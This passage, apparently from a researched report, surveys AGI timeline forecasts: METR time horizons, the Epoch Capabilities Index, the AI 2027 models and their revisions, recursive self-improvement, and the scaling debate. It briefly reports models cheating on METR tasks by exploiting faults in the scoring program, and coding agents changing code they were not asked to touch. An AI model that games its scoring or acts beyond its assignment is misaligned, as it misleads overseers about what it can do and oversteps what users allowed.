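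METR replies that the 80% horizon has doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, and it expects the same rate at higher reliability. It has not measured a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The experts on the Institute's panel apparently doubt that the trend will continue. In spring 2026, when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in 2027. Both groups expected a horizon of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos Preview came close to that before the survey had closed.

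METR's measurements are also weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for AGI. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of these and estimated the times for the other 26. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under 3 hours to over 12, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

Errors in the human times affect the horizon much more than the doubling time. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles too, and the line moves up without getting steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis under various assumptions about these errors. The horizons moved by a factor of up to 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One untested possibility is that METR happened to assign its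 best people to the hardest tasks, which could have made its doubling time wrong as well.

Cheating by models causes even larger errors. A model cheats when it gets the marks without doing the work, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting those attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have managed some of the tasks without cheating, but counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. The range spans 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR doesn't consider the result robust, and there are so few long tasks that a few disputed attempts can move the curve a long way.

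### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They involve no colleagues or competitors, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and nothing changes while the model is thinking. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks' messiness on 16 such features and found that models did worse on messier tasks, even when the tasks were equally long. But performance on messy tasks was improving at a similar rate, which is METR's main reason for thinking that the trend applies beyond its tests. The evidence is limited because even the messiest tasks had to be tidy enough to score automatically.

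The people METR timed also knew little about the projects they were working on. In one experiment, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a contractor 81 minutes and a staff member five. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might therefore take an experienced employee one to three hours. METR accepts this and compares its horizons to the work of a new hire or freelancer. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

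AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, completed real research tasks in 2026:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to these figures, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The October horizon is far below 16 hours, but the increase since March amounts to a doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. The calculation is rough, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, but the agents seem to have improved much more at finishing long tasks than at finishing short ones dependably.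 OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have given the agents different kinds of work as the models improved.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting upward for unclear or impossible requests. He puts Google's at about nine minutes. By his calculation, estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's, and the gap is growing.

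METR's comparison of contractors with its own staff could explain much of the 33-fold gap at OpenAI. If an insider works 5 to 18 times as fast as a newcomer, a factor of about two to seven remains, which messier tasks could explain. Naam's argument that the gap is growing is more damaging to the forecasts. A constant gap would delay the forecast dates by five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, but a growing gap would mean that METR's doubling time doesn't apply to real work.

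### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, without using task completion times. Epoch AI estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit the actual scores. An exam board can compare pupils who sat different papers in much the same way, provided enough pupils sat both. GPT-4 and a 2026 model can therefore be placed on the same scale even if no single benchmark would be useful for testing both.

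The best score on the index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score on OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen slightly faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

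Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times, or once every 4.3 months, close to the four-month estimates. But the index and the time horizons both depend mostly on tasks with answers that are easy to check, so their agreement is weak evidence about messier work. The index also has no score that stands for AGI, so a forecaster who extends the trend still has to choose which score to use.

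Anthropic's models may be improving faster than the overall trend. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and found that its models' scores on a similar internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8 (summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Naam points out that Anthropic spent part of this period catching up with its rivals, which would raise its own rate without raising the industry's best score. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

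### When the tests run out

Epoch AI's index needs benchmarks that the best models haven't yet mastered, and models soon master new ones. In July 2025, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, 50 mathematics problems meant to be hard even for specialists. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated 14 months after its release.

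Once models score close to 100% on a test, forecasters can no longer use it to track progress, because the curve flattens whether or not models are still improving. A rise from 5% to nearly 100% also can't be converted into progress towards AGI, because it depends on how hard the questions happen to be. The problems can also contain errors, so even the 100% mark can be wrong. When Epoch AI checked the whole FrontierMath collection in 2026, it corrected errors in 42% of the problems.

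METR has responded to the same difficulty with longer and more open-ended tasks, and published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

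Reinforcement learning may explain the difference. It works best where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics, and those are also the easiest abilities to benchmark. Choosing a good research question is harder to teach this way, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. Progress on that kind of work could be slower than METR's original trend, and there are still too few measurements to extrapolate from.

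## How does AI that automates AI research change the date?

Human researchers did most of the work behind the trends that METR and Epoch AI measure. If AI takes over that work, better models could speed up the research that produces the next ones, and AGI could arrive sooner than the trends suggest. How much sooner depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than further progress gets harder. The AI Futures Project has modelled this loop in detail. In December 2025, its model's date for automating coding moved three to five years later, mostly because its forecasters had rewritten the model. Three months later, they moved their own dates more than a year earlier.

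### When each round is faster than the last

Suppose a company counts its progress in doublings of software efficiency, meaning how much ability it gets from the same computing power. After each doubling, its better AI speeds up research by some factor, g. But researchers have also used up the easiest ideas, so the next doubling takes more research by a factor d. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d ÷ g

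If g is larger than d, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If d is larger, each doubling takes longer unless the company adds people or chips.

The table shows how many months each doubling takes when d is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year. In one column, each doubling of efficiency lets AI do all research work twice as fast, so g is 2. In the next, AI speeds up thinking and coding just as much, but researchers initially spend half their time waiting for experiments to run on a fixed number of chips. Halving the other half leaves 75% of the total time, so g starts at only 1.33 and keeps falling as waiting takes up a larger share of the time.

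| Doubling | AI speeds up all the work | AI speeds up half the work | No help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 16.9 | 27 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 22.8 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 32.3 | 60.8 |
| Total | 37 | 97 | 158 |

When AI speeds up all the work, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into four years. That is impossible, so g would have to fall or d rise at some point. When AI speeds up only half the work, this runaway acceleration never starts, but five doublings still take eight years instead of thirteen, so AGI can arrive years earlier.

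*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the runaway case, in which AI is enough to accelerate progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Automating all AI research would not necessarily lead to this, as the middle column shows, because a company that replaced every researcher with AI might still have to wait for chips.

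*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one generation of AI to the next. The number need not pass 1 at any particular level of ability, and it can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because a company has bought a lot more chips. Rapidly rising test scores are therefore weak evidence that improvements are compounding in this way.

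### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023, Tom Davidson added this loop to Cotra's method of forecasting from computing power. According to the AI Futures Project, his model still uses her comparison with the brain to estimate how much effective compute AGI requires. It then divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of these tasks than to do 20% of them.

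As AI takes over more tasks, more research gets done, though each gain in software efficiency takes more research than the last. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so better software raises it and lets AI take over still more tasks. With Davidson's own settings, his model puts AGI around 2040, and Epoch AI's later growth figures move that date to about 2030.

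Adding automated AI research to Cotra's forecast doesn't remove its main weakness, because someone still has to guess how much computing power AGI takes. The AI Futures Project instead bases that estimate on METR's time horizons.

### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. A supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder". To meet that definition, the company would have to be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

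Their simpler method extends METR's trend, starting from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 that doubles every four and a half months. Eli Lifland's central guess for the horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Both saw a substantial chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The dates below follow from these numbers alone.

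| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The full method adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts time because AI helps researchers along the way.

Their other method starts from the date AI masters RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds the months needed to go from the benchmark's well-defined tasks to the real job. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland allowed 18 months for AI to handle longer tasks, three for large and complicated programs, six for working without ready-made tests, and about 15 for everything else. If AI doubled that pace, the total of 42 months would shrink to 21.

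With Lifland's settings, the two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028. He suspected the models were leaving things out, so his own median was 2030. Jurkovic's was 2028, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch jointly gave 2033. The authors considered 2027 one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder, though all three overall medians were later. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028.

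Several newspapers later reported that the AI Futures Project had been confident about 2027 and had then postponed its prediction. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group objects that these articles compared its old most likely year with its new median. In a forecast with a long tail of later dates, the median comes after the most likely year, so part of the reported delay came from comparing the two.

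### Trouble with the curves

In June 2025, a physicist who writes online under the name titotal published a long critique of the model's equations and code. One objection concerns the accelerating version of METR's trend. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, all the doublings that could ever happen fit into

4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its starting value. The day would be the same even if the best model of March 2025 had managed tasks of only 15 nanoseconds. The date depends heavily on the 10% figure, which the forecasters chose by judgement and entered as a single value with no range. At 5%, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2032.

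Lifland and Jurkovic had a reason to expect acceleration. A person who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require more. They were unsure whether this would also be true of AI. METR's measurements can't settle the matter, because many curves fit them. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

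The formula for AI's help with research had problems too. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was already about 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic himself estimated that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. A programming error also exaggerated the future speed-up. If AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast once there is a superhuman coder, the authors meant the factor halfway there to be 1.87, but their program used 3.06. They later estimated that this error had made their median about nine months too early.

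The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that the model had errors and important limitations. Fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029, with Lifland's settings. But Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected most of the criticisms and argued that the alternative to modelling was to rely on intuition alone, which they considered worse. They are right that anyone planning for AGI has to use some estimate. Still, the original median deserved little weight, since correcting errors that outsiders found moved it by more than two years, and Lifland was wise to choose a later date than his models gave.

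### The rebuilt model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single three-stage model. Its forecasters run the model many times with different settings to get a range of dates.

The first stage ends with the automated coder, a slightly easier target than the superhuman coder. To estimate when it will arrive, the forecasters choose the time horizon they think an automated coder needs and extend METR's trend to that horizon. They relate horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time, so the trend can slow if companies run short of chips or money and accelerate if AI speeds up research.

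In the second stage, AI catches up with people in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends when AI matches the taste of the best human researcher and a company no longer needs human researchers. In the last stage, AI improves itself and becomes at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is how Kokotajlo and Lifland define AGI. It may then become superintelligent.

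Taste matters so much because chips are scarce. Once AI does all the coding, writing even more code helps little, because new programs have to wait for computing power before anyone can test them. An AI with better taste picks more informative experiments, so the company learns more from the same chips. In the formula above, better taste can keep g high when the number of chips is fixed.

The AI Futures Project estimates whether better research taste alone would make each doubling of the research speed-up faster than the last. In the old model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first took four months, five doublings would take 11 months at the old ratio and 30 months at the new one. The forecasters are very uncertain, however. The doublings get shorter in 38% of their simulations, and in 17% they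 shorten at least as quickly as in the old model. Companies will also keep adding chips, which speeds up progress in every case.

### Five years later, with little new evidence

With all settings at their median values, the old time-horizon method gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference as follows:

| Change | Delay |
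|---|---|
| AI helps researchers less before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
| New values for several settings, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year |
| The leading company's chips and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power, which the old model left out | about 1 year |

The first row includes a mistake. The old model in effect set d in the formula to 1, which meant that ideas never got harder to find and that AI that doubled the pace of software research would permanently double the pace of progress. The forecasters had not realised they were assuming this.

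Only about 0.6 years of the five-year delay came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the group had expected. A version of the old model without accelerating horizons gave a date of September 2028. The delay from that date is a little over three years, so the group describes the change as three to five years.

The forecasters' own medians, which include adjustments for what the model leaves out, moved by different amounts. The new model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for an automated coder, which he changed to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo felt the milestone could not be more than five years away, but he mostly trusted the model over his intuition and kept its median.

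This was honest work, and the new model is clearly better than the old one. But if rewriting the equations can move the forecast date by five years within a few months, with hardly any new facts about AI, the next rewrite might do the same. The spread of dates from running one model many times doesn't include that risk.

### The two forecasters' medians

The table gives each forecaster's own medians. The AGI dates for April 2026 are approximate because they were calculated by subtracting the AI Futures Project's announced shift of about a year and a half.

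| Published | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | none given | 2030 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

(The April 2026 update gives Lifland's earlier median for the automated coder as early 2032.)

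Kokotajlo and Lifland had already changed their forecasts by much more. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. Lifland's four-year move between April 2025 and January 2026 began before the rebuilt model was finished. His median had reached 2033 by July 2025, after he corrected the old model, and 2035 by November, after he saw early results from the new one.

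In April 2026, evidence had a larger part in the change. METR had published its enlarged task set, on which horizons grew faster, and Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models had kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland shortened his to four and a half. But Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone moves the date by

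log₂(3) × 4 ≈ 6 months

or about a third of his total change.

Whether each doubling takes less time than the last matters even more. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that his median moved from 2029 to 2034 if horizons doubled at a steady rate and his other settings stayed the same. With a steady doubling time of four months, it became 2030. He prefers an accelerating curve because he expects AI eventually to outperform people at tasks of every length, which no steady exponential would allow. That argument supports acceleration at some point but gives little idea of when it will start.

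### Coding speed-up and revenue

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast when an automated coder will arrive, because nobody knows what time horizon one needs. Its forecasters prefer the method based on coding speed-up, which is how many times faster a company's engineers work with AI than without it. A value of 1 means AI gives no help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate.

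Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was 2 at the time, that the extra part doubled every five months, and that it would be 20 when the automated coder arrived. The extra part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The table changes his estimates to other values that he discusses.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the extra part | Speed-up at automated coder | Date |
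|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | spring 2030 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |

The dates span three years, much less than the range produced by choosing different time horizons and curves. Even if AI were hardly helping engineers now, steady growth would bring the automated coder within four years. The method also avoids Naam's complaint that METR's tasks make AI agents look better than they are at ordinary work, because it is based on how much faster engineers do their actual jobs. But it depends on the growth rate, which is hard to measure.

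The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual sales to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, sales have grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Sales figures are easier to check than engineers' productivity, but they also rise when a company uses more of its chips to serve customers or raises its profit margins. Any given level of revenue is also only very loosely linked to the end of human coding.

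All three methods gave similar dates, and the group's forecasts were only slightly earlier than in April. The agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, since he had guessed the settings before working out the results. But the same person chose every setting, with the same general expectation of when AI would automate coding, and the forecasters admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple speed-up calculation before he chose his values for it. The agreement would be stronger evidence if people who expected different dates had chosen the settings.

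### From automated coding to AGI

Once the automated coder arrives, the date of AGI depends on how long the later stages take. In forecasts published around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo allowed about a year between the automated coder and AGI, and Lifland allowed about two and a half. They therefore disagreed about how quickly automated AI research would lead to AGI, as well as about when coding would be automated.

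Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three. The model alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised the figures mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips or automates the rest of the economy, which could relieve the shortage of computing power.

In August the group added a delay to its forecasting model between a discovery and the resulting improvement in AI. Earlier versions had let a discovery improve the AI at once, but a company usually has to retrain its AI before it can benefit from a better training method. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, their co-author, suspects there are other delays nobody has thought of, so in a quarter of his simulations he makes AGI arrive at least six months after the automated coder.

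### How strong is the loop now?

Estimates of how much AI currently speeds up coding range from almost nothing to a factor of four. At the low end, METR found that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, but thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now have several AI agents working on different tasks at once. When they do, the time taken to finish one task is a poor measure of how much they get done in a day.

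At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 with Claude Mythos Preview in an internal survey in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. About seven months earlier, staff had put the figure for an older model at 1.25. The two figures are hard to compare because the earlier one is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. People are also poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 lies between the surveys and METR's measurements. He also took into account a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI makes the labour of AI research as a whole 1.7 times as productive.

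The loop depends on how much AI progress itself speeds up, which none of these figures measures. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed in 2025 that making researchers 50% more productive might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, because experiments would still have to wait for chips. If algorithms account for half of all AI progress, as Jurkovic assumed for 2024, overall progress would be about 7.5% faster. A company's engineers could therefore notice a dramatic change in their work long before the change showed in the abilities of its models.

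Anthropic's scores have risen faster since October 2025. A feedback loop that is already strong could explain this, but so could catching up with rivals or buying more chips. To separate feedback from other causes, outsiders would need several quantities that *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* lists, including how well improvements carry over into successor models and how fast further progress is getting harder. Companies have most of the data for these and publish little of it.

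Research taste has the most influence on the later stages of the AI Futures Project's model, but the evidence on it is thin and mixed. Halstead cites preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. The group's work led Lifland to slightly raise his estimate of how fast AI's research taste is improving. But METR's results with test design, a more open-ended job, were disappointing. If they are the better guide to real research, companies could automate coding and still need human researchers to decide what to try next.

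## Why do informed forecasters disagree by decades?

In spring 2026, Eli Lifland's median date for AGI was about 2033, while the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied a median of about 2057. Both had access to the same models and much the same test results. Different definitions of AGI explain some of the gap. Forecasters also disagree about whether present methods are enough, whether the supply of chips, electricity, money and data will keep growing, and how quickly capable AI will change the economy.

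### Disagreement under a shared definition

Changing the definition of AGI can move a forecast date further than most arguments about technology. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the researchers' combined date was 69 years later when the question was about occupations instead of tasks. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AGI arrived in early 2026, according to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (2026), because the best models are now "as smart as a person" and answer his questions better than almost any expert would. Someone could agree with him about the answers and still doubt that any model could do an accountant's job.

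But experts also disagree when the target is fairly clear. The Institute's panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert said 60%, but Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter gave about 81% or more and another quarter about 30% or less. Across all the panel's questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes roughly half of the variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

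### Are present methods enough?

Today's frontier models grew out of large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) names four drivers of their progress: initial training on huge amounts of text, reinforcement learning, more computing while the model works on an answer, and the software that turns a model into an agent. In March 2025 Todd argued that all four would keep driving progress through 2028, and so far they have. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, restated his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, data and the length of training.

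The record so far supports forecasters who expect current methods to lead to AGI, since developers have repeatedly made models more capable without first working out what intelligence is. But steady gains on tests can't show that the same methods will produce the abilities still missing.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called LLMs "not a viable path" to humanlike intelligence in Paris in September 2026, as reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His main reason is that text is unusually easy to predict. A model can give a probability to every possible next word, but not to every possible next second of a video. A person who sees a car slow down at a junction expects it to turn, and doesn't try to predict how each leaf behind it will move. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture,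 similarly predicts a simplified description of what will happen, without the details. He hopes it will produce world models, which let an AI predict the consequences of its actions.

He also compares how much data LLMs and children learn from. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* gives his figures, in which a token is a word or part of one:

LLM: 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes

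four-year-old: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

By this count, which LeCun rounds to about 100 terabytes, a small child has seen more data than an LLM has read. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what reaches the eye hardly changes from one second to the next, and children born blind also learn to reason well.

The best evidence from 2026 against LeCun's view is GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that measures how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzle environments. Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than people on 96% of the levels, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems can't learn how a new environment works. But Astra got that score with a harness, the software around a model, that suited it particularly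 well. With the benchmark's standard harness, it scored 62.7%. The puzzles are also deterministic, so the same action always has the same result, which isn't true of driving on a busy road.

In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), LeCun grants that LLMs excel at coding and mathematics, but says that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can and no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in hours. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) suggests an explanation for this gap that doesn't depend on any limit of LLMs. AI systems have overtaken people at tasks they can practise easily, and lag where each attempt is slow or expensive. A company with 1,000 computers can test 144,000 ten-minute programs a day, but only 2,000 six-month projects a year. The paper proposes that AI agents practise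 mostly inside a world model and occasionally check the results against reality. If that works, developers could keep their present training methods and add a good simulator.

LeCun's dates are also closer to his opponents' than his language suggests. In 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer. In Paris he said that AI would probably surpass human intelligence eventually, but not in the next three years. Someone who agrees with him about LLMs could therefore still expect human-level AI in the mid-2030s. His examples of driving and robots have little bearing on definitions of AGI that leave out physical work, like the one the Institute gave its panel. LeCun himself considers AGI the wrong goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that human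 intelligence isn't general and proposes judging AI by how fast it learns new tasks.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is more concerned with reliability. Suppose an AI gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes. Its chance of finishing a hundred steps without an error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

At 99.9% reliability per step, the chance of completing the whole task rises to 90%. So a model can seem almost perfect in a short demonstration and still be useless for long jobs, though small improvements in reliability can make a large difference.

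Marcus has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough without explicit rules and symbols. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called Astra impressive and felt vindicated because it had written itself compact symbolic descriptions of the puzzles it was solving. He called the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expected many failures on open-ended work. He thinks Astra may meet one or two of the ten AGI criteria he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI* (2026).

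In November Marcus added that AI companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023 and don't like to admit it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, offers some support for this. Anthropic accidentally published the assistant's harness in March, and Infobae cites an estimate that 98.4% of its roughly 500,000 lines are infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request for an action and the program carries it out. That percentage is weak evidence of how much reasoning the conventional code does, since handling files and permissions takes many lines but little reasoning. But if this is the hybrid Marcus wanted, companies are already adding what he thought was missing, which is a reason to expect AGI sooner.

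Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has visibly changed his mind. In October 2025 he put AGI about a decade away and said that AI agents didn't work. Dr. Web's *Größte Veränderung in zwei Jahrzehnten* reports that by January 2026 agents were writing 80% of his code, up from 20% in November. He still complained that they acted on wrong assumptions without asking, wrote a thousand lines where a hundred would do, and changed code they hadn't been asked to touch.

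By October 2026 Karpathy was describing AI that could do years of expert work in weeks. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* gives his estimate of how few people can use it, and his view that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift". His ten-year estimate predates this change, so it may no longer be his view. His account also suggests that well-informed people may disagree because they are judging AI by different systems.

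Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, agrees with the critics that important pieces are missing. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI was "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). In April he listed continual learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems. Yet by October he expected AGI in two to three years, down from five to ten in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Hassabis and the critics disagree more about how long the missing pieces will take to develop than about what they are, and nobody has a good way to estimate how long that will be.

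Forecasts could differ by more than twenty years depending on whether the forecaster thinks scaling is enough to reach AGI. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their review, associate confidence in scaling with dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, the need for a few targeted innovations with the 2030s or 2040s, and the need for a radical departure with the 2050s or later.

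### Will the inputs keep growing?

The computing used for the largest training runs has recently grown about 3.6 times a year, while the computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.3 times a year, so the cost of the largest run has grown roughly 2.7 times a year. If that run costs $1 billion today, the same growth would bring the cost to $1 trillion in seven years, more than any company's yearly sales. Spending on training can't keep growing at this rate far into the 2030s unless AI makes the economy much larger.

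Forecasters disagree mainly about whether growth will slow before or after AGI arrives. The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. Epoch AI's index of model scores, which was still rising by about 14 points a year in September 2026, doesn't yet show a slowdown.

A slowdown could change forecasts substantially. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will reach the length of a 40-year career in April 2030. If each doubling took one year from January 2027 onward, they would reach that length in late 2036. If each took two years, they would reach it in mid-2046. Better algorithms could partly make up for slower growth in computing power, and algorithms have already improved much faster than Cotra expected.

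Data may run short first. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2026 and 2032, developers will have used all the high-quality public text written by people. Developers can replace some of it with AI-generated text, and reinforcement learning lets models learn from their own attempts. Both methods work best when a computer can check the result, so a shortage of text might hardly slow progress in mathematics but hold it back in management or law.

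Chips and electricity depend on factories and power lines that take years to build. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* breaks its forecast into steps that must all succeed, one of which is massively increasing chip and power production. The paper gives that step a 46% chance and transformative AGI a 0.4% chance overall. Multiplying the chances of many steps easily produces such a low figure. Ten steps with a 58% chance each have a combined chance of 0.4%, but raising each to 75% makes the combined chance 5.6%.

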